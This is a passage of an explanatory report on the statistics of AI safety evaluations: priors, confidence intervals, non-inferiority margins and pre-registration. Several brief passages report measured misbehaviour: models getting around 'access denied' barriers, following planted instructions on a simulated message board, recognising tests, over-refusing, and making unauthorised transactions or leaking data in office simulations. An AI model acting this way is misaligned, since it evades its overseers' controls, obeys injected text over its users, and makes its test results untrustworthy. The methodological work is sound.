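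## When is it reasonable to doubt a loss more than a gain?

The biologists who blamed their methods for odd results were often right, and a developer can have similar reasons to doubt a loss. Staff who have spent months making a model safer have reason to expect better scores, so they need stronger evidence to believe that scores fell. A large, sudden drop may also mean the test is broken. But some gains deserve more doubt than losses do, and even an improbable loss can be worth investigating.

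### What Bayes' rule allows

Bayes' rule describes how much a piece of evidence should change a belief. It is simplest in odds, where a probability of 20% becomes odds of 1 to 4:

odds after the test = odds before the test × strength of the evidence

The prior is what someone believed before the test, expressed as odds. The Bayes factor is the strength of the evidence, measured by how many times more likely the result would be if the belief were true than if it were false.

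Suppose there is a 20% prior probability that a new model has got worse. A model that has got worse receives a disappointing score two-thirds of the time, and a model that hasn't receives one a third of the time. A disappointing score doubles the odds of a decline from 1:4 to 1:2, a probability of 33%. A good score halves them to 1:8, or 11%. The two results are equally strong evidence, but after either one the model probably hasn't got worse. The good score makes us 89% sure that there was no decline. To be equally sure that there was one, we would need a result 32 times as likely from a model that has got worse as from one that hasn't.

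Medical researchers reason the same way about treatments. According to *Acceptance of anomalous research findings*, even when two treatments produce the same positive result in essentially identical studies, it may be right to accept the plausible one and call the other unproven. A case from psychology supports this caution. In 2011, Daryl Bem reported that 100 people had guessed the future position of a hidden picture correctly 53.1% of the time, significantly better than chance. Sceptics wanted much more evidence before believing that people could see the future. *Prior beliefs and the interpretation of scientific results* (Eidels, 2023) recounts that ten laboratories later repeated the experiment with 2,115 people, who were right 49.89% of the time.

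A developer's prior is rarely that strong. Training for safety makes a gain more likely on the behaviours that staff worked on, but training for other goals can make a model less safe. Google suggested this had happened with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The developer's record is a better guide than its intentions. In OpenAI's safety tables for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, counted earlier, 22 of the 35 scores that changed fell. Some of those falls were surely noise, but a developer with that record would struggle to justify a prior of only 20%.

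### Sudden drops and broken tests

Suppose a fault in the set-up causes a ten-point drop in 3% of test runs, while a model has a real ten-point decline in 1% of releases. About three-quarters of these drops will then come from faults, so staff who see a drop should check the set-up first. But the drop has raised the probability of a real decline from 1% to 25%. Until someone finds a fault, staff should be much more worried than they were before the test.

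Such faults get into published reports. On 22 September 2026, 19 days after publishing the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI replaced the model's scores on HealthBench, its test of medical answers, to correct a misconfiguration. The correction is weaker evidence that faults cause losses, because OpenAI didn't state in its change log whether the misconfiguration raised or lowered the scores.

A fault in the test set-up can raise or lower a score, depending on what the test measures. A missing tool or a cut-off answer will usually lower the score on a test of ability. The same fault may raise the score on a safety test, because a model that returns an empty answer hasn't broken any content policy. The possibility of a broken set-up is therefore a better reason to doubt a sudden loss of ability than a sudden loss of safety.

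### Scrutinising unwelcome evidence

People also use their prior beliefs to judge the quality of evidence. *Biases in the Interpretation and Use of Research Results* (MacCoun, 1998) describes a study, published in 1993, in which Jonathan Koehler gave people weak or strong beliefs about invented issues and then showed them research. They rated studies that agreed with those beliefs more favourably, especially when the beliefs were strong.

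Koehler sent an invented telepathy experiment to 195 parapsychologists and 131 sceptics, varying its quality and its result. *Koehler's influence on my prior beliefs* (Ersby, 2013) reports that 38% of the parapsychologists and 30% of the sceptics replied. Both groups rated the experiment higher when its result matched their beliefs. This tendency was somewhat stronger among the sceptics, but with so few replies the difference was only marginally significant.

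Koehler thought that a Bayesian might defend such ratings on the grounds that a result that conflicts with well-established knowledge is a sign that something went wrong. This defence works for faults that readers can't see, but less well for methods that the report describes, because a procedure for choosing targets at random doesn't become worse when the result is unwelcome.

In *Disagreement, Dogmatism, and Belief Polarization* (2008), the philosopher Thomas Kelly defends examining an argument more closely because you disbelieve its conclusion, but not rating it lower for that reason. He imagines Socrates arguing for the immortality of the soul to Cebes, who doesn't believe in it. Cebes would be a dogmatist if he rejected the argument simply because he believed its conclusion was false. But if his disbelief makes him examine the argument closely, and he finds that Socrates has used a word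 in two senses, that flaw is a good reason to reject the argument, whatever made him look for it. Scientists likewise spend more time on results their theories can't explain, and Kelly doesn't think this is unreasonable.

By the same reasoning, OpenAI's explanation of the hate score isn't weaker just because OpenAI looked for it after a disappointing result. If the translation requests caused the low score, they are a good reason to doubt the loss.

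Kelly does not accept that contrary evidence deserves less weight. If it did, a person's conclusion would depend on the order in which the evidence arrived. A developer that saw a good result and then a bad one would trust its model more than a developer that saw the same two results in the opposite order.

Closer scrutiny also has a drawback, because it tends to find the flaws in only one side's evidence. In a 1977 experiment that MacCoun describes, reviewers who disliked a paper's findings were more likely than those who liked them to notice an accidental typing error that mattered to the method. Kelly concludes that people who know about this tendency should have less confidence in the beliefs that benefit from it. A developer that knows it has rechecked mostly losses should therefore be less sure that its model improved.

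*Virtuous and Vicious Selective Scrutiny* (2021), a reply to Kelly, adds that such scrutiny is rational only if the person is open to accepting the unwelcome evidence. Outsiders can't observe a developer's openness directly, but they can see whether the developer ever confirms a loss after reviewing it, as OpenAI sometimes has.

Hahn and Harris (2014) argue that anyone who calls unequal treatment a bias must show that it leads to systematic errors and that these errors make people's conclusions less accurate. One suspicious footnote in a system card can't establish either point.

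They also argue that choosing where to look is usually less harmful than distorting what one finds, because nobody can be sure in advance what will turn up. They make an exception for cases where people can tell beforehand which sources will favour them. Rechecking only losses comes close to that exception, because correcting a fault that explains a low score will usually raise the score.

### Counting the prior once

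Someone who thinks a loss is unlikely should use that belief only once, in the starting odds. *The JASP guidelines for conducting and reporting a Bayesian analysis* explain that a proponent and a sceptic who agree on the statistical model should change their beliefs to the same degree. In the example above, the disappointing score doubles the odds for both the developer and a sceptic, though they still disagree. The developer moves from 20% to 33%, and a sceptic who started at 50% would move to 67%.

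A developer that reasons "a decline is unlikely, so this score must be noise" uses the prior twice, once as a starting point and again to dismiss the evidence. The error grows with the number of tests. If ten independent tests of this kind give five good scores and five disappointing ones, the results cancel out and the probability of a decline should still be 20%. A developer that counted the good scores and dismissed the others would put it below 1%.

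This developer could also predict the outcome of its own testing. Dorst, in *Polarization is Not (Standard) Bayesian*, points out that beliefs which move in a predictable direction violate standard Bayesian updating. Before the example test, the chance of a disappointing score is 40%. The average of the two possible conclusions, weighted by how likely each one is, should equal the prior:

0.4 × 33% + 0.6 × 11% = 20%

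If the developer stays at 20% after a disappointing score, the average falls to about 15%. Even before anyone runs the test, the developer can then expect it to be reassuring.

The sign-reversal check is a practical way to avoid this mistake, and it has some experimental support. According to MacCoun, Lord and colleagues found in 1985 that asking people how they would have judged the same study with the opposite result stopped them favouring studies they agreed with, while telling them to be unbiased did not.

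### Why some gains deserve more doubt

Developers choose which version of a model to release, and sometimes which test runs to report. If they choose by score, they will tend to pick results that were partly lucky, which statisticians call the winner's curse. The score will usually fall when someone repeats the test, an example of regression to the mean.

Suppose a developer compares ten versions of a model. Their true scores have a standard deviation of 1 point, and the test adds random error with a standard deviation of 2 points. On average, the version with the best score will appear 3.4 points better than a typical version, but only 0.7 points of that lead will be real. With the same random error, choosing the best of five runs of a single unchanged model will also overstate its score by about 2.3 points on average.

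Outsiders suspected something like this when OpenAI changed the scores in its launch post for Astra. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that the changes mostly favoured Astra, although two of Anthropic's scores also rose. In Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026), the Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy described how companies rerun tests under different conditions to get higher scores. OpenAI told Fortune that most evaluations vary by a few points with the version of the model, the surrounding software and the run. This variation could explain the changes without deliberate selection, but it is also large enough to make selection worthwhile.

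The choice of prompts can favour a new model too. Suppose two models each answer 10% of questions wrongly, and half of each model's errors are on questions the other also gets wrong. On a test made only from the old model's errors, the old model will fail every question and the new one will fail half, although they are equally accurate. OpenAI tests for factual errors with conversations in which users of its earlier models had reported mistakes, and found that Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra may well be more accurate, but the test would favour it to the extent that the reported mistakes were Sol's.

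To guard against inflated gains, OpenAI built several alignment tests only after it had finished training Astra. One measures whether a model tries to get around barriers such as "access denied" messages. GPT-5.6 Sol tried in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. Astra can't have trained on that test, so the gain deserves more trust than one on a test that staff used during training. Another test put instructions to misbehave on a simulated message board. Sol followed them 52% of the time and Astra never did, but OpenAI had "repeatedly revised" the test to bring out such behaviour. If staff kept revising it until Sol failed, the comparison would favour Astra.

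A loss on a measure that nobody trained for, or used to choose the released version, hasn't been through this selection, so there is no particular reason to expect it to shrink when someone repeats the test. But a critic who quotes only the worst result in a card is also selecting, and should expect that loss to be smaller on a repeat. If none of 17 independent scores has really changed, the largest apparent loss will still average about 1.8 standard errors.

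Selection can also give a developer a good reason to doubt a loss. If the old model's published score was the best of many scores, an equally good successor will probably score lower. The developer can check whether the loss is real by testing both models again.

A reported loss may deserve extra trust because the developer had no wish to find it. Eidels asks whether the same is true of a scientist's evidence against her own theory, and leaves the question open. If she worked as carefully as a rival who favoured the result, there is little reason to give her finding more weight. But developers don't always check gains and losses equally carefully. A loss that remains after staff have searched hard for a fault in the evaluation has passed a stricter test than a gain nobody rechecked.

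Some doubts about gains concern what they mean rather than whether they came from luck. *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, a review on LessWrong, asks whether some of Astra's better behaviour is good news or a warning sign, a question that repeating the tests wouldn't resolve.

### Investigating a loss that is probably not real

People leave a building when the fire alarm sounds, even though most alarms are false, because staying during a real fire would be so much worse. MacCoun gives a formula for such decisions. Applied to a possible decline in safety, it tells a developer to investigate when the probability of a decline is greater than:

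cost of a needless investigation / (cost of a needless investigation + cost of missing a decline)

If missing a real decline is ten times as bad as investigating needlessly, an investigation is worthwhile when the probability of a decline is above 1/11, or about 9%. In the earlier example, the disappointing score raised that probability to 33%. Staff should still believe the model probably hasn't got worse, but they should investigate.

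At these costs, staff should investigate after the good score too, because it leaves an 11% chance of a decline, which is still above the threshold. Lowering the probability from a prior of 20% to the threshold would take a result at least 2.5 times as likely without a decline as with one, and a single weak test can't provide that. If missing a decline cost only three times as much as an investigation, the threshold would be 25%, and staff would investigate after the disappointing score but not after the good one.

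Actions that do more harm when they are unnecessary need higher thresholds. If delaying the release unnecessarily were half as bad as releasing a model that had got worse, the threshold for delaying would be 33%. The same disappointing score clearly justified an investigation, but it would make the decision to delay a close call.

If mistakes about losses and mistakes about gains do unequal harm, that can justify different decisions about them, but MacCoun stresses that it can't justify different readings of how strong the evidence is. A developer may decide that a possible loss isn't serious enough to stop a release, but it shouldn't then report that the model is unchanged.

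### The cost of believing every loss

Treating every loss as real would also lead to bad decisions. OpenAI tested Astra on simulated office work with and without a policy telling it when to ask the user for permission. With the policy, unauthorised transactions fell from 6.8% to 4.3%, but data leaks rose from 4.3% to 4.5%. Someone who took every loss as real would conclude that asking for permission makes the model leak more data.

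The results for other models make this unlikely. The same policy reduced data leaks in all three GPT-5.6 models, from 14.1% to 8.8% in Sol's case, so there is good reason to doubt Astra's small loss. The policy also cut the overall rate of bad outcomes by more than half in each of those models, which is a good reason to believe Astra's small overall gain, from 3.4% to 3.0%. Here it is reasonable to doubt a small loss more than a small gain, and readers can check the reason in the same table.

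False alarms also use up attention. If 17 scores vary only by chance, eight or nine will fall in a typical release. Hospital staff who hear too many false alarms from patient monitors can become slower to respond, a problem known as alarm fatigue. Evaluators who had to treat every fall as an emergency might likewise miss a serious one.

A developer under pressure to remove every apparent rise in violations could make its model refuse more requests, including harmless ones. OpenAI tests for this and reports that Astra handled both harmful and harmless requests better than earlier models.

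Punishing every loss would also reward developers for publishing fewer scores. If nothing has changed and each score is equally likely to rise or fall, a developer that publishes two independent scores has a 25% chance of reporting no losses, while one that publishes 17 has a chance of about 1 in 131,000. The developer that tested more thoroughly would almost always look worse, though nobody appears to have measured how strongly this incentive affects system cards.

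### What developers would need to disclose

MacCoun accepts that people may hold different standards of proof, provided they make them explicit. In the cases described so far, developers gave reasons for doubting particular losses but didn't estimate how likely a loss had been beforehand. Four kinds of unequal treatment can be legitimate if the developer discloses the information that readers need to check them:

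| Unequal treatment | When it is reasonable | What the developer should disclose |
|---|---|---|
| Believing a gain more readily than a loss | Past results make a loss less likely | The prior and its basis, separately from the strength of the new evidence |
| Checking a sudden drop first | Faults often cause such drops | What staff checked, what they found and whether they corrected every model's score |
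| Doubting a gain more than a loss | Staff trained for the measure or used it to choose a version | How they used the test, and how many versions and runs they compared |
| Investigating a loss that is probably not real | Missing a decline would cost much more than checking | The threshold for acting and the costs behind it |

If a report stated the developer's prior separately from the evidence, readers who disagreed with that prior could substitute their own. No disclosure justifies giving a result less weight simply because it is a loss.

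## What would error bars and margins fixed in advance change?

A developer that separates its prior from its evidence still has to show how strong the evidence is, which it can do with a confidence interval. It can also set a margin, the largest loss it would tolerate. If it fixes the method and the margin before testing, the results largely determine whether it can write "improved", "on par" or "worse".

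### An interval for the change between two models

Suppose two models answer the same 500 prompts. The old model fails 25 and the new one fails 35, including 15 prompts that both models fail:

| | New model passes | New model fails |
|---|---|---|
| Old model passes | 455 | 20 |
| Old model fails | 10 | 15 |

The failure rate rose 2 points, from 5% to 7%. The standard error of this change would be 1.5 points if each model had answered a separate set of prompts. Comparing the models prompt by prompt reduces the standard error.

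The paired method that Miller recommends starts with the difference on each prompt. A prompt counts as 1 if only the new model fails it, −1 if only the old model does, and 0 if they agree. With b prompts of the first kind, c of the second and n in total, the change and its standard error are:

change = (b − c)/n = (20 − 10)/500 = 0.02

standard error = √{[(b + c)/n − (change)²]/n} = √(0.0596/500) ≈ 0.011

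The paired standard error is therefore 1.1 points, and the 95% interval runs from a gain of 0.1 points to a loss of 4.1. Miller suggests publishing the paired difference, its standard error and the correlation between the two models' scores, which is 0.48 here. Outsiders can't work out the standard error or the correlation from two pass rates, but a developer with the individual results can do so with little extra work.

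The interval only just includes zero, so the choice of threshold matters. An exact McNemar test gives a p-value of 0.099, which is not significant at the usual 5% level but is at the 10% level OpenAI used in its GPT-5.6 forecasts. A developer that chose the threshold after seeing the data could get either answer.

### Prompts that resemble one another

The calculation above treats the 500 prompts as independent. For prompts that share templates, Miller's clustered formula adds up the deviations within each group before squaring them:

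standard error = (1/n) × √[sum over groups of (sum of each prompt's difference minus the average difference)²]

When the deviations in a group mostly have the same sign, they add up instead of cancelling, and the standard error grows.

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested a small mathematics model on 100 problems at a time. When every problem came from a different template, the score typically varied by 2.7 points from one draw of problems to the next. With ten templates and ten versions of each, it varied by 9.2 points. The simple formula gave 95% intervals of about the same width in both cases, but in the second case they contained the true score only about half the time.

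Survey statisticians measure this loss of precision with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts per group and ρ is the correlation within a group. If the 500 prompts came from 50 templates with ten prompts each, and the differences within a template had a correlation of only 0.1, the design effect would be 1.9. The standard error would be multiplied by the square root of 1.9, rising from 1.1 points to 1.5, which would cancel the whole benefit of pairing.

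A test with few groups contains too little information to estimate ρ well. In Qiu's ten-template case, even resampling whole templates gave intervals that contained the true score only 85% of the time. Estimating ρ from separate pilot data and widening the simple intervals to match raised this to 93–98% on the tests with repeated templates. Developers usually have results from several earlier models on the same safety prompts, so they could estimate ρ before testing a new one. But Qiu studied the accuracy of single models, and the correlation could be higher or lower for changes in safety.

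### Repeated answers

Averaging K answers to each prompt reduces only the error from chance in the answers, dividing the variance from that source by K. In one of Miller's examples, with 198 questions, going from one answer per question to ten lowers the smallest reliably detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5.

Averaging helps most when the answers are the larger source of noise. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that this is usually the case. On a coding test with 164 questions, two typical models had to differ by about 11 points for the difference to be significant, but pairing and averaging together reduced this to 2 to 4 points. All of Wang's data came from tests with correct answers, so the balance may be different on safety tests.

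The best way to narrow error bars can differ between tests with similar scores. NIST describes two reasoning tasks on which a group of models averaged about 83%. On questions about simple tables, the models answered each question fairly consistently, but some questions were much harder than others. On questions about logical validity, the difficulty varied less and the answers to each question varied more. Repeating each question would therefore help more on the logic task, while adding questions would help more on the table task.

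Making a model always choose its most likely next word removes random variation in its answers, but Miller advises against this shortcut because it changes the behaviour the evaluator wants to measure. In one of his examples, it also turns all of that variation into variation between questions, which averaging several answers to each question can't reduce.

The table shows how these choices affect the example. The last row assumes that half of the paired variance came from chance in the answers and that the average loss stayed at 2 points.

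| How the evaluator tested and analysed the models | Standard error | 95% interval for the change |
|---|---|---|
| Separate prompts for each model | 1.5 points | gain of 0.9 to loss of 4.9 |
| Same prompts, paired | 1.1 points | gain of 0.1 to loss of 4.1 |
| Same, but with ten related prompts per template | 1.5 points | gain of 0.9 to loss of 4.9 |
| Paired independent prompts, ten answers to each | 0.8 points | loss of 0.4 to 3.6 |

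### Different graders and small tests

Grading the same answers twice shows how much the marks change, but that is only part of the error. In *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026), a panel of three AI graders marked every answer three times. Chance in the answers added 1.6 to 3.1 times as much variation as chance in the marking. Repeated marking by the same panel also doesn't show how differently other graders would have marked the answers.

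That difference can be much larger. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, had three AI graders mark 141 responses to prompts from a safety test. Disagreements involving the graders accounted for 73% of the variance in the average score, while the wording of the grading instructions alone accounted for less than 0.5%. On this test and a test of political ideology, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% too small. Adding prompts doesn't remove the variance that comes from the choice of grader.

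Messing's figures are for scores, not for changes between models. Much of a grader's strictness cancels out when two models are compared, unless the grader is stricter with one of them, as OpenAI suspected with the translation requests. Using several graders can reveal this, but deciding which grader is right requires human labels or other outside evidence.

The simple formula for error bars becomes unreliable on small tests. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, simulated tests with known true scores. With 100 questions, intervals that should have contained the true score 95% of the time did so 92.5% of the time.

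Bowyer and colleagues recommend Bayesian intervals or, for a single score, the Wilson interval, which stays between 0% and 100%. After a perfect score on n prompts, the lower end of the 95% Wilson interval is n/(n + 3.84). If OpenAI's extremism test had 53 prompts, GPT-5.4's score of 1.000 would be compatible with a true pass rate as low as 93%. With 500 prompts, the choice of method matters much less, and a simple Bayesian calculation moves each end of the paired interval by about 0.1 points.

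### When a model is "on par"

In an ordinary significance test, the developer assumes that nothing has changed and checks whether the data contradict this. In a non-inferiority test, the developer assumes that the new model is worse by at least the margin and has to show otherwise. The model passes if the whole 95% interval for the loss lies below the margin. A small sample therefore makes the model more likely to fail a non-inferiority test, whereas it makes it easier to report no significant decline in an ordinary test.

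Suppose the developer in the example had set a margin of 3 points. The interval runs from a gain of 0.1 points to a loss of 4.1, so it includes both no change and a loss larger than the margin. The developer could neither conclude that the model got worse nor rule out an unacceptable decline, so the correct word is "inconclusive". "On par" would be a stronger claim, because it implies that the models differ by less than the margin in either direction.

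| 95% interval for the change, with a 3-point margin | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Gains only | Improved |
| Includes zero, with no gain or loss as large as 3 points | On par, within the margin |
| Includes zero and gains above 3 points, but no loss as large as 3 points | Not worse by more than the margin, possibly better |
| Losses only, all smaller than 3 points | Worse, but within the margin |
| Includes both zero and losses above 3 points | Inconclusive about a decline |
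| Losses only, some above and some below 3 points | Worse, possibly by more than the margin |
| Losses only, all above 3 points | Worse by more than the margin |

If the scores were reversed, with failures falling from 35 to 25, the interval would run from a gain of 4.1 points to a loss of 0.1. The new model would pass the non-inferiority test, but the developer still couldn't call it "improved", because the interval includes zero. The verdicts differ because the margin protects against losses, but the standard for claiming a real change is the same in both directions.

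OpenAI described all of GPT-5.5's content scores as "on par". With a 3-point margin, three of its losses compared with GPT-5.4 would have received three different verdicts. The prompt counts below are those inferred earlier from the published decimals, and the intervals use a Wilson-based method for two separate samples.

| Category | Prompts (inferred) | Failures, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 | 95% interval | Verdict |
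|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonviolent illicit behaviour | 300 | 0 and 2 | gain of 0.7 to loss of 2.4 | On par, within the margin |
| Extremism | 53 | 0 and 4 | gain of 0.6 to loss of 17.9 | Inconclusive |
| Self-harm | 458 | 6 and 19 | loss of 0.7 to 5.2 | Worse, possibly by more than the margin |

The three-point margin is only an illustration, and OpenAI might have had good reasons to choose a different margin for each category. But three points would justify "on par" only for the first result, and the other two would need a much larger margin.

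### How many prompts a margin requires

A strict margin needs a large test. If the two models are really equally safe, the number of prompts needed for an 80% chance of passing a non-inferiority test is approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × D/M²

Here M is the margin and D is the share of prompts on which the models disagree, 6% in the example. Halving the margin quadruples the number of prompts:

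| Margin | Independent prompts needed |
|---|---|
| 3 points | about 520 |
| 2 points | about 1,180 |
| 1 point | about 4,700 |
| 0.5 points | about 18,800 |

If the new model is really 1 point worse, a 3-point margin also requires about 1,180 prompts, because the interval has to fit within the remaining 2 points. With ten related prompts per template, the design effect of 1.9 would nearly double all of these numbers. Miller uses a similar formula for an ordinary test, but assumes more disagreement between the models, and calculates that detecting a 3-point difference takes 969 questions. He suggests that new evaluations have at least 1,000.

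Many safety tests are probably much smaller than that. With 53 prompts and the same rate of disagreement, a developer could expect to rule out only losses of about 9 points or more. The developer could honestly report that result, but few readers would find it reassuring.

A margin in percentage points can also be too wide when scores are near the ceiling. If the old model fails 0.2% of prompts, a 3-point margin allows the failure rate to rise sixteenfold, to 3.2%. A developer could set the margin as a ratio instead, but testing against it requires very large samples when failures are rare.

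Small permitted losses can add up too. With a 3-point margin, ten successive releases could each lose just under 3 points and pass a non-inferiority test, yet the last would be nearly 30 points worse than the original model. Medical statisticians call this biocreep. Comparing every new model with a fixed earlier model, as well as with its direct predecessor, would show the decline.

### Heart risk in diabetes drugs

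Medicine has used such margins to judge safety as well as effectiveness. In 2007, Steven Nissen and Kathy Wolski combined trials of the diabetes drug rosiglitazone and found 43% higher odds of a heart attack among patients who took it. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) responded in December 2008 with guidance for makers of new type 2 diabetes drugs. The agency asked them to compare the rates of serious heart problems in patients taking the new drug and in a control group, and to report the ratio with a 95% interval.

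The FDA's decision depended on the upper end of the interval. If it was 1.8 or higher, the evidence was not good enough for approval. If it was between 1.3 and 1.8, the FDA could approve the drug but would generally require another trial afterwards to show that the upper end was below 1.3. If it was already below 1.3, the company generally didn't need another trial.

Under this rule, a company couldn't rely on a lack of statistical significance. A small trial might find a ratio of 1.1 with an interval from 0.6 to 2.0. The increase wouldn't be significant, but the drug would fail because the trial hadn't ruled out an 80% increase in risk. By the standard formula, a trial of a drug that added no risk would need about 122 heart problems across both groups to have a 90% chance of meeting the 1.8 limit, and about 611 to meet the 1.3 limit.

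In the large trials that followed, several drugs reduced heart risk. A trial of saxagliptin with more than 16,000 patients found no increase in the main combined measure of heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths, with an upper limit of 1.12. But that result did not rule out harm on narrower measures, and hospital admissions for heart failure rose by 27%.

In March 2020, the FDA withdrew the 2008 guidance and proposed a replacement without the 1.8 and 1.3 limits. None of the completed trials had found the kind of increased risk of heart attacks or strokes that prompted the rule. The FDA instead asked for at least 4,000 patient-years of experience with a drug, including enough older patients and patients with heart or kidney disease.

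AI developers could adopt the two-stage approach by requiring a loose margin before release and a stricter one once they have data from real use. They could also relax a margin after many releases without a problem, as the FDA did, provided that they announced the change before testing the next model. The comparison is limited because a drug stays the same after approval, while developers may update a model every few weeks. A trial that takes years would be useless for such a model, but a developer can collect tens of thousands of test responses in far less time.

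### Many metrics at once

The more scores a developer tests, the more likely it is that at least one will be significant by chance. If 17 independent scores haven't really changed, the chance of at least one significant result at the 5% level is 58%. A false result is as likely to be a gain as a loss, and the chance of at least one false gain is 35%.

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance threshold by the number of tests, so with 17 scores a result would need a p-value below about 0.003. A developer might apply this correction only to losses, which could sound reasonable because some scores will always fall by chance. The chance of at least one false loss would then be about 2.5%, while the chance of at least one false gain would stay at 35%, fourteen times as high.

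Any correction therefore has to cover every score, whichever way it moved. The Benjamini–Hochberg method is less strict than Bonferroni. It limits the expected share of false results among those the developer calls significant. The developer ranks the p-values from smallest to largest, compares the first with 0.05 × 1/17, the second with 0.05 × 2/17, and so on, then calls every result significant up to the last one that falls below its limit. If the two smallest p-values were 0.001 and 0.004 and the rest were large, both results would be significant under this method, but only the first would be under Bonferroni.

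Correcting for multiple comparisons makes real changes harder to detect. With the Bonferroni threshold for 17 scores, a test needs almost twice as many prompts to keep the same power. A developer might reasonably use a corrected threshold for the gains and losses it announces and an uncorrected one to decide which losses to investigate, since a needless investigation may take little effort.

If a model has to pass every non-inferiority test, its developer doesn't need to correct for multiple tests before claiming that no score fell by more than its margin. The developer could make that claim wrongly only if a score that truly fell too far passed its own test. But a safe model could easily fail at least one test. If an unchanged model has an 80% chance of passing each of 17 independent tests, it has only about a 2% chance of passing them all. To raise that to 80%, each test would need about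 2.2 times as many prompts, or roughly 1,170 instead of 520 for a 3-point margin. A developer could reduce this burden by naming a few main safety measures in advance and treating the rest as warnings.

### What a narrower interval cannot repair

Suppose two models are equally safe, but the grader wrongly flags an extra 2% of the new model's responses. With 500 prompts, the confidence interval for the change in safety score might run from a gain of 0.1 points to a loss of 4.1. With 50,000 prompts, it would run from a loss of 1.8 points to a loss of 2.2. The larger test's result would be precise and statistically significant, but wrong.

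Grading errors can also make models look too similar. A grader that misses half of all violations will halve the apparent difference between two models, so a real 4-point loss looks like 2 points and may fall within a 3-point margin. This is more dangerous in a non-inferiority test, because an insensitive evaluation makes the developer more likely to pass. The developer should first show that the evaluation can detect a known difference, for example by including an older model that is clearly less safe.

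*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) describes a test of whether models can solve virology laboratory problems, where a higher score may mean a greater risk of misuse. In OpenAI's report, o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% when they had to choose one correct answer. The test's makers later used a harder version that required every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. Error bars on the first result might have supported "no change", but the easier version may have been too close to its limit to show the difference.

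A narrow interval doesn't make the prompts representative. If a test contains only English prompts, adding more English prompts won't show whether the model has become less safe in other languages. And if a new model recognises tests more often than the old one, its better behaviour may not carry over to real use, however many simulated scenarios the developer runs.

Developers can sometimes measure these errors directly. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI checked its forecasting method by simulating conversations with GPT-5.5 and comparing the estimated violation rates with those from real use. The estimate for the typical category was off by a factor of 1.2, mostly because of chance. OpenAI couldn't check its published forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had since changed the method too much. This kind of check measures how far test results are from what happens after release, which no confidence interval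 can do.

### What developers report and what the rules require

In *Measuring What Matters* (2025), Andrew Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 papers on language-model benchmarks and found that only 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models. Researchers do have guidance, such as the checklist for machine-learning authors reproduced in *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (2026). Under this checklist, authors should report error bars, confidence intervals or significance tests, at least for their main claims. They should also explain which sources of variation the error bars include, and avoid bars that extend to impossible values such as negative error rates.

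Reed and colleagues used STREAM, a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, to compare three reports on new models from spring 2025. Under STREAM, developers should report the number of test items, the number of runs and the uncertainty in the results. All three reports included versions of the same virology test, but only Google DeepMind's, for Gemini 2.5 Pro, gave labelled confidence intervals for it. OpenAI's and Anthropic's gave human scores for comparison, which Google DeepMind's omitted. None of the three developers stated concretely what result would have changed its conclusion, which a margin is meant to specify. The comparison covers only one kind of risk and three unusually detailed reports, so it can't show how common confidence intervals are in alignment testing.

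Government guidance recommends more than developers usually provide. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes a draft on automated testing that NIST, the US standards institute, published in January 2026. The draft advises evaluators to report confidence intervals or standard errors and to avoid claims broader than the test supports (Smith, 2026, *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*). The guidance is voluntary. In July, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science built on the draft and recommended power analysis when choosing a test.

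The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closer to a requirement. Developers can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The Network notes that the code's safety chapter requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity means that a test supports the conclusion drawn from it, so a developer that inferred "no decline" from 53 prompts might fall short. But this standard is general and doesn't require an interval for every score. Developers also send their full safety reports to the EU's AI Office, and the public may see only a summary.

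California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and the results. It doesn't require sample sizes, confidence intervals or margins, and many of the scores in a system card concern smaller harms that the law doesn't cover. These developers must also publish a safety framework that describes how they incorporate national and international standards and accepted industry best practices. NIST's advice on uncertainty could therefore affect what they report, but the law lets each developer decide how to apply it.

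## What would pre-registration change?

A margin is useful only if the developer chose it before seeing the results, and readers usually can't check that. Pre-registration would let them check, because the developer writes down its measures, margins and analysis before testing and files the plan somewhere that records the date. The developer can still change the plan later, but readers can see what changed and whether the developer had already seen the scores.

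### How a dated plan limits choices

Evaluators make many defensible choices after they have the scores, such as whether to leave out faulty prompts, which version of an older model to compare with, and which tests to group together. In the sign test of GPT-5.5's scores, changing only how the tests were grouped moved the p-value from 0.013 to 0.23.

Experiments on AI make this flexibility easy to exploit, because another run may take seconds and cost pennies. In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Vaccaro (2026) tested whether language models show anchoring, a tendency to give answers closer to a number mentioned earlier. Across 2,430 combinations of model, prompt, question and analysis, the results ranged from strong anchoring to strong anchoring in reverse, and a researcher could have reported any of them.

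These choices can hide a loss even if everyone is honest. Suppose a new model is less safe, and staff could analyse the results in three reasonable ways, each with an 80% chance of detecting the loss. If they commit to one analysis, they will miss the loss 20% of the time. If they try all three, the chance that at least one shows no significant loss is up to 49% (1 − 0.8³), and they may find that one the most convincing. The true figure would be lower, because analyses of the same responses tend to agree. For an unchanged model, the same freedom raises the chance of finding a false significant gain from 2.5% to as much as 7%.

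A dated plan can also cover the search for explanations. If OpenAI had registered a rule for reviewing responses in every category, it could still have found the translation requests behind GPT-5.5's hate score. But readers would have known that staff had looked just as hard for faults in the categories that improved.

### Evidence from medicine and psychology

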